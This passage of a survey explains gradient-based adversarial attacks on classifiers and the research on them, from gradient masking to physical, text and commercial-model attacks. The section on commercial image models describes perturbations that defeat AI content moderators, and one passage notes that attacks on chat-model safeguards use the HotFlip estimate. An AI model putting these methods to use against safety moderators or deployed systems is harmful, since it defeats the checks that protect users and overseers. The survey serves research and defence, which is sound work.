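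BPDA is a poor shortcut for attacking diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, whereas a diffusion purifier changes even a clean image substantially. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a network trained to stand in for a purifier gave gradients no more useful than random noise. A second attack reduced accuracy to 14.1%, but it took two data-centre graphics cards two days to attack 64 images, and the purifier was a weakened version. An evaluator who lacks the time or hardware for such an attack may conclude that a purifier is robust when it isn't.

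### The claim for reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) reported that training classifiers with reinforcement learning protects them against gradient attacks. During training, the network guesses a class and receives a reward if the guess is right. Half of the time it guesses at random to explore. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% for the same network trained normally.

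Their other tests largely undermine this result. Under Auto-PGD, the two networks had almost the same accuracy, 16.7% and 15.4%. Adversarial examples computed on the normally trained network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%, while running PGD directly on that network reduced it only to 49% in the same comparison.

Zou's group also examined why PGD fails. On the normally trained network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the network trained with their method, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the last, and the gradients were only about a sixth as long. Zou and colleagues accept that the adversarial examples are still there and that their training only makes them harder to find. Their title is accurate for PGD but too broad for gradient attacks in general, which include Auto-PGD.

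PGD also seems to have performed poorly in this study. Its ℓ2 budget was 7, more than 20 times the average perturbation that Carlini and Wagner needed for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. An attack with that budget should have reduced accuracy to zero, but even the normally trained network kept 5%.

Zou's group propose combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The combination kept 36.3% accuracy under Auto-PGD, compared with 24.9% for their adversarial training alone. But as before, transferred adversarial examples did more damage than a direct attack. Direct PGD left 47% to 49% accuracy, while examples from the conventionally trained adversarial model reduced it to 22.6%. Masking may therefore also explain part of the improvement.

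### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a failed attack rather than a robust model:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. In Sabre's original evaluation, 100 steps of PGD did less damage than a single step.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. Transferred examples reduced thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, when its developers' white-box attack had left 80%.
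- Attacks without a limit don't always succeed. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image uniformly grey, so accuracy should be no better than guessing. The error-correcting codes still had nearly 40% at this budget.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none. Athalye's group suggest trying 100,000 or more random points.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. This sign applies to iterative attacks, since a single step can overshoot even without masking.

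Some of these signs are easy to spot in a published table. In Sabre's tests on speech commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.40% under seven steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified the problem when Carlini gave it a screenshot from the Sabre paper and a published checklist.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five checks as a sufficient test, although some defences that add random noise mask gradients without showing the usual signs. Zhang's group tested the attack more directly, on a problem with a known answer. They retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one in only 60% of these tests.

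A stronger attack reducing accuracy less than a weaker one is a sign of gradient masking, but it can also have other causes. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked a spiking network that detects objects in photographs. Ten steps of PGD reduced its detection accuracy by 92.0%, while 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a stronger method, reduced it by 89.4%. They argue that this isn't masking, because Auto-PGD was much better at lowering the attack loss, which was the total confidence of all detections. It removed 89% of the detections, compared with 29% for PGD. An evaluator should therefore compare the attack loss as well as the accuracy before inferring masking.

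### Whether the broken defences are typical

An adversarial example within the stated perturbation budget counts against a claim of robustness, no matter how the reviewer chose which defence to test. Enough such examples prove that the published accuracy was too high, but not that the idea behind the defence is worthless, and Tramèr's group explicitly avoid that conclusion.

Selection matters more when estimating how often defences fail. Carlini had good reason to expect Sabre to break, because its paper contained impossible results. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and when they expected several to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They reported every defence they selected, but the failure of all thirteen still cannot be used to estimate the overall failure rate.

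The 2018 review is less open to this objection because Athalye's group used a rule to select defences from a whole conference. They left out two defences with proofs and one claimed to be secure only against black-box attacks. Even if the nine were a random sample of all defences, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 40% to 97%. In Croce and Hein's larger 2020 test, robust accuracy fell by more than 10% for about a quarter of the models. The true share of models with masked gradients may be higher, because a standard attack misses some masking.

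Skilled reviewers do not break every defence they test. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the published results for adversarial training, and found none of the warning signs. A related method from the same conference also held up, though its developers had claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. After years of stronger attacks, RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group with a robust accuracy only three percentage points below the 47% reported in the 2018 review.

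Adversarial training is far from a complete solution, since that network fails on more than half of the images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered images and doesn't generalise to kinds of attack absent from training.

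## Text, files and physical objects

The attacks described so far treat the input as a list of numbers that the attacker can set to almost any value. Someone who edits a PDF file, a road sign or a sentence has less freedom. Some edits would break the file, a camera changes how the sign looks, and no word lies halfway between two others. The attacker can still follow the gradient, but has to build these limits into the search.

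### Adding keywords to a malicious PDF

Biggio and colleagues tested their 2013 attack mainly on detectors of malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of objects labelled with keywords, such as /Comment or /OpenAction, and the detectors count how often each keyword occurs. The training files contained about 100 different keywords, so the detectors represented each file as a list of about 100 counts.

Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but the format lets anyone append a new version with extra objects. The attack could therefore raise counts but not lower them:

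minimise g(x) over x, subject to x ≥ x₀ and Σ_i (x_i − x₀_i) ≤ d_max

Here g is the detector's score for "malicious", x₀ lists the original counts, and d_max is the number of keywords the attacker may add. Counts are whole numbers, so an ordinary gradient step would give an impossible file. The proposed attack instead moves to the neighbouring list of counts that best matches the direction of the gradient. Suppose the derivatives of g are −0.2 for /Comment, −0.6 for /PageLayout and +0.9 for /JavaScript. Removing a /JavaScript object would lower the score most, but the constraint allows only additions, so the attacker adds a /PageLayout.

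The group collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and split them five times into equal training and test sets. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake, then measured the share of malicious files it missed as d_max, the maximum number of keywords the attack could add, rose from 0 to 50. The linear support vector machine missed almost all of the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized. Evading a support vector machine with a distance-based kernel took somewhat more additions. An attacker without access to the model did nearly as well by training a surrogate on 100 files that the target detector had labelled.

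Neural networks seemed much more robust. Their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the search stopped after a few steps for most malicious files. When the group added the term that draws a sample towards legitimate files, the attack crossed the flat region and evaded the networks far more often. Their apparent robustness was therefore partly what researchers would later call gradient masking.

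Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found the same problem in kernel machines. When the kernel is very narrow, each training example affects the score only nearby, and the score is flat between examples. On a toy dataset, a wide and a narrow kernel both gave 100% test accuracy. Gradient descent reached the boundary with the wide kernel, but with the narrow kernel it took many more steps or moved away. Han and Rubinstein recommend narrower kernels as a defence. But they also report that, on models with several classes, following the gradient of the ratio between two class scores can work better than ordinary gradient descent, so some of that robustness may also be gradient masking.

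Biggio's group changed lists of counts and reported no tests on rebuilt files. They argue that rebuilding is straightforward for these detectors, because an attacker can insert comments to raise the /Comment count or add pages to raise /PageLayout. But one new object can raise several counts, so the file may not match the list that the search produced. Matching is harder for detectors that use short sequences of characters, because no simple edit produces a chosen list of features. For these, the group suggest editing the real file at every step, keeping its features as close as possible to those given by the gradient step.

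### A printed turtle

An attacker who alters a physical object controls its surface but not the angle, distance or light in which it will be photographed. Most attacks don't account for this. In a table of 50 classic methods, Yan and Yin mark only two as physical, the basic iterative method and expectation over transformation (EOT).

Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* shows that rotating an adversarial image can undo the attack. An ordinary attack with a budget of 2/255 made Inception v3 classify a photograph of a cat as guacamole, but the effect disappeared when Athalye rotated the image by 22.5°. A second attack averaged the loss over ten random rotations at each step, and the resulting image still fooled the model after rotation. This attack also had a larger budget, 8/255, so averaging may not explain the whole improvement.

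Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had introduced EOT for this purpose before reviewers used it against randomised defences. They optimised an object's texture, the pattern of colours on its surface:

maximise E[ln p_t(r(x)) − λ‖r(x) − r(x₀)‖] over textures x

Here r renders the object with a given texture in a random pose, p_t is the probability of the target class, and λ sets the penalty for visible changes. The group measured those changes in a colour space where pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people.

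For a given pose, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so r(x) = Mx + b, where x is the texture. The gradient with respect to the texture is Mᵀ times the gradient with respect to the picture. The software computes a new M and b for each pose, and the attack averages over 40 poses per step. To save time, the attack reuses up to 80% of the poses in the next step.

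The group attacked Inception v3 and chose all target classes at random. For the printed objects, they also simulated camera noise, changes in lighting and the printer's large colour errors.

| Test | Classified as the target | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated views | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 textured 3D models, simulated views | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 2% |
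| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 10% |

The figures for the printed objects come from 100 photographs of each, taken from different positions around it. The network classified unaltered prints correctly every time. Many of the wrong labels other than the target were still close to it, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

The experiment proves that such objects exist, but two prints are too few to estimate reliably how often the method would work on others. In simulation, success varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. A perturbation that works across a wider range of views generally has to be larger, which makes it easier to see, and some of the altered textures were noticeable.

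### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked existing objects instead of printing new ones. They wanted stickers that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit while looking like ordinary graffiti to people. Their search solves:

minimise E[L_t(x_i + T_i(S·δ))] + λ‖S·δ‖ + P(δ) over δ

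L_t is the loss for the target class and x_i is a photograph of the sign. The mask S is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, and T_i moves and turns the stickers to match the sign's position in the photograph. P(δ) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the design, it multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours, so the product is zero if the colour is printable.

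The group chose where to put the stickers by first running the search over the whole sign with an ℓ1 penalty, which concentrates the changes where the classifier is most sensitive. They averaged over real photographs taken from different distances and angles as well as over synthetic changes, because simulation can miss physical effects.

They trained two classifiers, one on US signs (91% test accuracy) and one on German signs with US stop signs in place of the German ones (95.7%). For the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles up to 60°. For the moving tests, they filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images classified as the chosen speed limit.

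| Change to the sign | Classifier | Stationary | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti text | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white abstract stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary test used only 15 positions, so a single photograph changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points. Some attacks also succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45°, for example, the classifier for US signs gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

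The group cropped each image around the sign by hand. When they used partly random crops, the abstract stickers made the US classifier output the chosen speed limit in 70% of images and the German one in 60%, although the classifiers still misread the sign in 90% and 100% of images respectively. A car's software has to find the sign before it can read it, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that these stickers did not fool standard object detectors. Eykholt and colleagues reply that an improved version of their attack did. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a pattern of dots on the camera instead of altering signs.

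### Shape and lighting

Texture is only one of the things that determine how an object looks. If the program that draws the scene is differentiable, the attacker can continue the backward pass from the pixels to the position of a lamp or the shape of a surface. If the program draws the picture x from scene settings u, the chain rule applies as it does to a preprocessor:

∇u L = J(u)ᵀ ∇x L

Here J(u) holds the pixels' derivatives with respect to the settings. Suppose a scene has two lamps, A and B, and two pixels that feed the small example network:

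x₁ = 0.5A + 0.1B

x₂ = 0.1A + 0.3B

With both lamps at 1, the pixels are (0.6, 0.4), where the network's margin is 0.2 and its gradient is (3, −4). The margin's derivative for lamp A is 3 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.1, and for lamp B it is 3 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.9. Dimming A to 0.85 and brightening B to 1.15 changes both pixels indirectly and lowers the margin by 0.3, to −0.1, so the network misclassifies the image.

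Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, applied this to rendered scenes. They described lighting as a sum of smooth patterns over all directions, which rules out unnaturally sharp variations. By changing only the light, they made a classifier label a T-shirt as a miniskirt and a street sign as a water tower. To change a shape, they moved the corners of the small triangles that make up its surface, which alters the direction each triangle faces and so its brightness. The classifier labelled one reshaped jaguar as a cat from one side and a dog from another. Each search took a few seconds.

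The gradient is harder to compute at an object's edges. When the object moves slightly, a point in the picture can jump from the object's colour to the background's, and differentiating the sampled colours misses this jump, much as differentiating a rounding function misses its jumps. Liu and colleagues ignore these changes in visibility. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (Li, 2019) accounts for them by taking extra samples along the edges.

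Li tested the method on a rendered stop sign with 2,256 adjustable settings, including the sign's shape and the positions of the sun and camera. After five steps, an image classifier labelled the sign a handrail. Li does not present this as a reliable attack, because rendered scenes differ statistically from photographs. A real attacker would also rarely control the sun or the camera. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) describes a related attack in which altered textures made object-tracking software drift off its target.

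### Estimating the effect of a word swap

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and computes its answer from the embeddings. Gradients can be computed for embeddings as they can for pixels, but a gradient step usually ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any word, as *Elephant in the Room* (2020) explains. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) tried the sign step on a short description of a motorcycle. The classifier's answer changed from "means of transportation" to "company", but the new text was unreadable.

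The attacker can instead use the gradient to compare real words. Let e_a be the embedding of the present token, e_b that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Near e_a the loss is roughly linear, so:

change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which represents each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. By the chain rule, the derivative for token b is e_b · g, and subtracting the derivative for token a gives the same formula. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) still uses the estimate in this form.

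One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible word swap at every position. Trying every swap in a three-word text with a 30,000-word vocabulary would take about 90,000 forward passes.

In a small example, a classifier correctly labels "truly good film" as positive. Each word has an embedding of two numbers, and the classifier adds the three embeddings to get x = (x₁, x₂). The margin is 4(x₁ − 0.5)² + x₂ − 0.2. The embeddings are (0.1, 0.2), (−0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.3), so x = (0, 0), where the margin is 0.8 and its gradient is (−4, 1). The attacker looks for a word swap that makes the margin negative without changing the meaning much.

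| Swap | Change in embedding | Estimated change in margin | Actual change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| film → movie | (0.05, 0.05) | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| good → nice | (0.1, 0) | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| good → fine | (0.3, −0.1) | −1.30 | −0.94 |
| good → superb | (1.0, −0.1) | −4.10 | −0.10 |

The estimate ranks "superb" far ahead, but that swap barely lowers the margin. Swapping in "fine" lowers the margin to −0.14, so the classifier errs. Like a single large gradient step, the estimate leaves out the margin's curvature. The error here is four times the square of the change in the first number, which comes to 0.01 for "movie" and 4 for "superb". Taking smaller steps doesn't help, because there is no word a quarter of the way from "good" to "superb". Attackers commonly use the estimate to shortlist swaps, then run the model on each one.

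### HotFlip on text classifiers

Ebrahimi's group attacked a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attack recomputes the gradient after each edit and uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising versions of the text. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, since all the later characters in the word shift by one place. The group allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters and rejected any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary.

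The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories even when the group required a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong answer. At a required confidence of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" alone switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Fooling a classifier by swapping whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be the same part of speech and to have a similar embedding, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. The strict rules may explain this low rate more than any weakness in the gradient does. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*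 (2021) uses a different gradient method to reduce a model's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%, and reports that the altered texts stayed closer to the original meaning than those of earlier attacks.

### How well the estimate predicts the real loss

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the estimated ranking of token swaps with the true ranking. The token ranked first by the estimate was the best choice 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. A token picked at random from 30,000 would almost never be either, so the estimate is informative but a poor guide to the single best swap. These figures come from systems that retrieve documents for a search query and may differ for classifiers.

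An earlier adaptation of HotFlip for retrieval picks a random position and tests the 150 swaps with the best estimates there. Su and colleagues instead tested the best five swaps at each of 30 positions, which takes the same number of forward passes. On one retrieval system, this raised the attack's success rate by 15 percentage points on one dataset and 17 on another.

Attacks on the safeguards of chat models rely on the same estimate. *ADAPT* (2026), which studies how to find text that activates particular features inside a language model, found that the estimate's errors are not purely random. The estimate favours certain common tokens more than chance would explain and undervalues others that do lower the loss. A longer shortlist helps only if it includes the undervalued tokens.

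### Search without gradients

Text attacks often work without gradients, because a vocabulary is finite and an attacker can try words directly. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) describes the usual greedy approach. The attacker deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's probabilities change, then replaces the most important words one by one until the classifier misclassifies the text. This needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also works in a black-box setting.

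*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) compared the two approaches on text classifiers. A greedy search guided by gradients succeeded more often than one guided only by the model's outputs, and took between a fifth and a third of the time. Part of this advantage may come from one of the classifiers switching off 5% of its units at random, since that noise can easily mislead a search that changes one word at a time and uses only the outputs. An attack that relied on the gradient alone did badly when it could replace only a few words, which is consistent with the errors in the gradient's estimate for large jumps.

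Later papers disagree about which approach is stronger. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* attributes the weakness of earlier text attacks partly to their reliance on queries, while *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) describes many gradient methods borrowed from image research as not effective enough. Each paper was introducing its own attack, so neither assessment is neutral. The 2018 timings support the more modest claim that gradients save a white-box attacker time when the attacker uses them to narrow down the candidates and then chooses between those using the model's real outputs.

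## Tests on deployed systems and the behaviour of real attackers

Companies rarely publish the weights of the models they deploy, so an attacker usually can't run a backward pass on the target. The attacker can instead compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target, or query the target many times and estimate the gradient from its outputs.

### Using another model's gradient

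The attacker runs an ordinary fixed-budget attack on the surrogate and submits the result to the target. How well this works depends on how closely the two models' gradients align. If the target is the small example network, its margin at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.2 and the margin's gradient is (3, −4), so the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 0.04. If the surrogate's gradient there is (5, 0), the cosine similarity of the two gradients is 0.6, and a step against the surrogate's gradient lowers the target's margin only 60% as fast as a step against its own gradient. The perturbation must then have length 0.04/0.6, or about 0.067.

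A surrogate gradient that poorly matches the target model's gradient is still useful when the input has many values. For a linear classifier of photographs with 150,528 values, following a surrogate gradient whose cosine similarity to the target's gradient is 0.1 requires a perturbation ten times the minimum length. Following a random direction typically requires one about 390 times the minimum.

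Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in 2013 by testing the examples computed for each of six MNIST networks on the other five. Of the 30 pairs, nine had error rates below 10% and three had error rates above 70%, the highest being 87.1%. Those three were all pairs of linear networks, and their perturbations were larger than most, with distortions of 0.1 or 0.14 rather than about 0.06. Some of the middling error rates reflect little or no transfer. The linear network with extreme weight decay misclassified 21% to 25% of the examples from four of the other networks, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

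The group also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the training images. Examples computed on one caused an error rate of 5.9% on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the group scaled up the same perturbations from a distortion of 0.062 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. A minimum-norm example lies barely past the surrogate's decision boundary, so a small difference between the two networks' boundaries can mean that the target still classifies it correctly.

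### Transfer to commercial image models

Current attacks transfer to commercial chat models that read images. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used three public CLIP models as surrogates. CLIP models turn images and captions into embeddings that can be compared. The attack alters a photograph until its embedding resembles those of a different, chosen image and its captions. The group asked each commercial model to describe both the altered photograph and the chosen image, and counted the attack as successful if a judge model scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5.

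At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on average 77.1% of the time across ten commercial models, with rates from 62.3% to 85.7%, and made no queries during the search. Six earlier methods averaged between 0.6% and 65.5%. The table shows what raised the average success rate across six of the models.

| Change to the attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Three surrogates instead of one | 60.0% | 81.4% |
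| Four surrogates instead of three | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Ten random crops per step instead of three | 71.7% | 81.4% |
| Switching off random units in the surrogates | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| A budget of 16/255 instead of 8/255 | 47.7% | 81.4% |

Extra surrogates, crops and randomness make it harder for the search to settle on a perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one network. Momentum has a similar effect. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 59 black-box attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that examples also transfer better between models trained with the same strategy.

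The attack with ten crops took about 245 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues used it to hide unsafe content from models acting as moderators. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning before answering did not reliably protect either model.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested a different attack in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* They covered parts of each image, recorded how a model's description changed, and concentrated the perturbation on the parts that affected the description most. When they used an open model to find these parts, the attack succeeded on 93% of images against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using the target model instead raised the rates to 97%, 85% and 70%, but took 121 queries per image.

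These percentages depend heavily on how the test is run. The earlier method FOA-Attack, which both studies tested, succeeded on 92% of images against GPT-5 in the second study but only 35.0% against GPT-5.4 in the first. The second study's looser similarity threshold of 0.3 may explain part of that gap, but it can't explain why the method did worse against Claude 4.6 in the second study (20%) than in the first (50.2%). Both studies found that transfer to commercial models is common, but neither gives a reliable rate for any one model.

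### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker who can see the target's scores can estimate its gradient by numerical differentiation. Changing one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a colour photograph. A cheaper estimate uses n random directions u₁ to u_n and a small step σ:

g ≈ (1/n) Σ_k [L(x + σu_k) − L(x − σu_k)] / (2σ) · u_k

Each term needs two queries and measures the slope in one direction. The estimate has a cosine similarity of about √(n/d) with the true gradient, where n is the number of directions and d is the number of input values. For the photograph, 1,505 directions give a similarity of 0.1 and take 3,010 queries, and an attack may need a new estimate at each step. A surrogate whose gradient has the same similarity would provide that gradient without any queries.

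Attackers can combine the two approaches by using a surrogate model to choose directions and queries to correct them. Zheng and colleagues found that such hybrid attacks needed fewer queries and smaller perturbations. Images far from the decision boundary took more queries regardless of the method.

When a system returns only a label, the attacker starts from an input that the system already misclassifies and moves it towards the original input, keeping it misclassified. Near the decision boundary, the attacker can try small random changes and compare those that preserve the error with those that remove it. The difference between the averages of the two groups points roughly at right angles to the boundary, as a gradient would. Each query returns only a yes or no, so this usually takes more queries than an attack that sees scores. Other query attacks, such as Square Attack, don't estimate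 a gradient.

Many deployed systems are hard to query in this way. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues describe one example, Facebook's spam filter, in slides for their 2023 talk *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The filter's first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including repeated queries. The filter also combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result.

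### Traffic signs and four commercial cars

Laboratory tests had shown that printed stickers could fool sign classifiers, but few researchers had tried them on commercially available cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They computed three published attacks meant to make a sign undetectable, including the one by Eykholt's group, using two public object detectors as surrogates. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, giving 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign.

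Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models. Both successes involved the stop sign on the same car and worked in all three runs. The group had to rebuild all three attacks because the code was not public, but this is unlikely to explain the failures, since their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the surrogates.

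Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed the sign's position. An attack meant to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because one success is enough. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, that attack succeeds 65% of the time.

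Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that failed had it. The surrogates may have been too different from the models in most of the cars.

The group drove at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons and repeated each test three times. With so few runs, three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. The group estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. The study is good evidence that an attack's success on research models doesn't predict its success on a given car, but it doesn't show that cars are safe from attacks designed to account for their memory.

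### What phishers do instead

Researchers can show that an attack is possible without showing whether criminals use it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers rely on simple tactics, so security staff have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

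They also obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the group found tricks that had been known for decades.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes such a detector, which compares a screenshot of each page with the genuine pages of well-known brands. It treats an identical page as genuine, a very similar one as phishing and a very different one as harmless. Pages in between join a queue for human analysts. Most of the phishing pages that the company supplied from this queue were poorly made, but some of the better ones deceived nearly all of the 126 participants in a study. The attackers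 therefore did not need gradients to fool either the detector or their victims.

A 2021 contest also suggests that attackers can use expertise instead of computation. Contestants had to alter phishing pages to evade a black-box detector in as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. A criminal might prefer the faster approach, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the time and effort an attack takes.

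More recent sources have not changed this conclusion much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a 2026 paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese's group for this, so it isn't an independent check. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. They had to build special software to get past cloaking, in which a site hides its malicious content from automated scanners. Cloaking keeps the classifier from seeing the page, so the attacker doesn't need to find a perturbation.

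### Gmail and a model with public weights

The clearest case of a gradient being useful against a deployed system involves Gmail, which used a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used, so Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) were able to run a white-box attack, with Google's permission, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

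Their search used the gradient to choose promising bytes, tried replacements and kept the best. They changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments in a PDF. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats. They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. This test is only a proof of concept, because they used one file that popular virus scanners already missed, and they had to remove its ".pdf" extension.

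Keeping Magika's weights secret gave only partial protection. The group trained a surrogate on similar data and used it to attack a retrained copy of Magika. With ten bytes changed, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the group had the target's weights. Training more surrogates brought the rate close to that of the white-box attack. Google then deployed a stronger defence, and a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

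### Two readings of the field evidence

On one reading, gradient attacks matter little in practice. An attacker wants to deliver malware or steal a password, and will choose the easiest method that works. If removing a logo or hiding a page from scanners is enough, computing a gradient is wasted effort. Apruzzese's group conclude that researchers should measure all the resources an attack takes, including people's time, and should value defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

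On the other reading, gradient attacks measure the worst case, which matters more as defenders block simpler attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that real gradient attacks are very rare, but argue that an attacker should prefer them against Gmail, because changing a few bytes to misdirect the file was easier than disguising the malware from a specialised scanner. They don't expect any defence to eliminate adversarial examples, and aim only to stop the model being the weakest part of the system.

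The two readings address different questions, because the phishing evidence concerns what attackers usually did in 2022, while the Gmail and image-model tests concern what they could do now. The first reading has better support for phishing and spam. It is weaker for systems with public weights or good public surrogates, where computing the gradient takes little work.

The field evidence also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, which favours the first reading. The phishing analysts saw only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A successful gradient attack could make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, and the analysts would never see that page. Similarly, Boulila and colleagues studied only messages that recipients had noticed, and an incident database contains only what somebody has discovered and reported.

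Small samples add to the uncertainty. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. If attackers had used gradients to make 1% of all such pages, a random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none of them. Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" when asked at the end of their talk whether real attackers compute gradients.

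Even when someone detects an attack, they may not be able to tell how the attacker found it. For example, an attacker could arrive at the same thirteen altered bytes in a PDF by using gradients or by trial and error.

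## Who can run these attacks: software, surveys and AI agents

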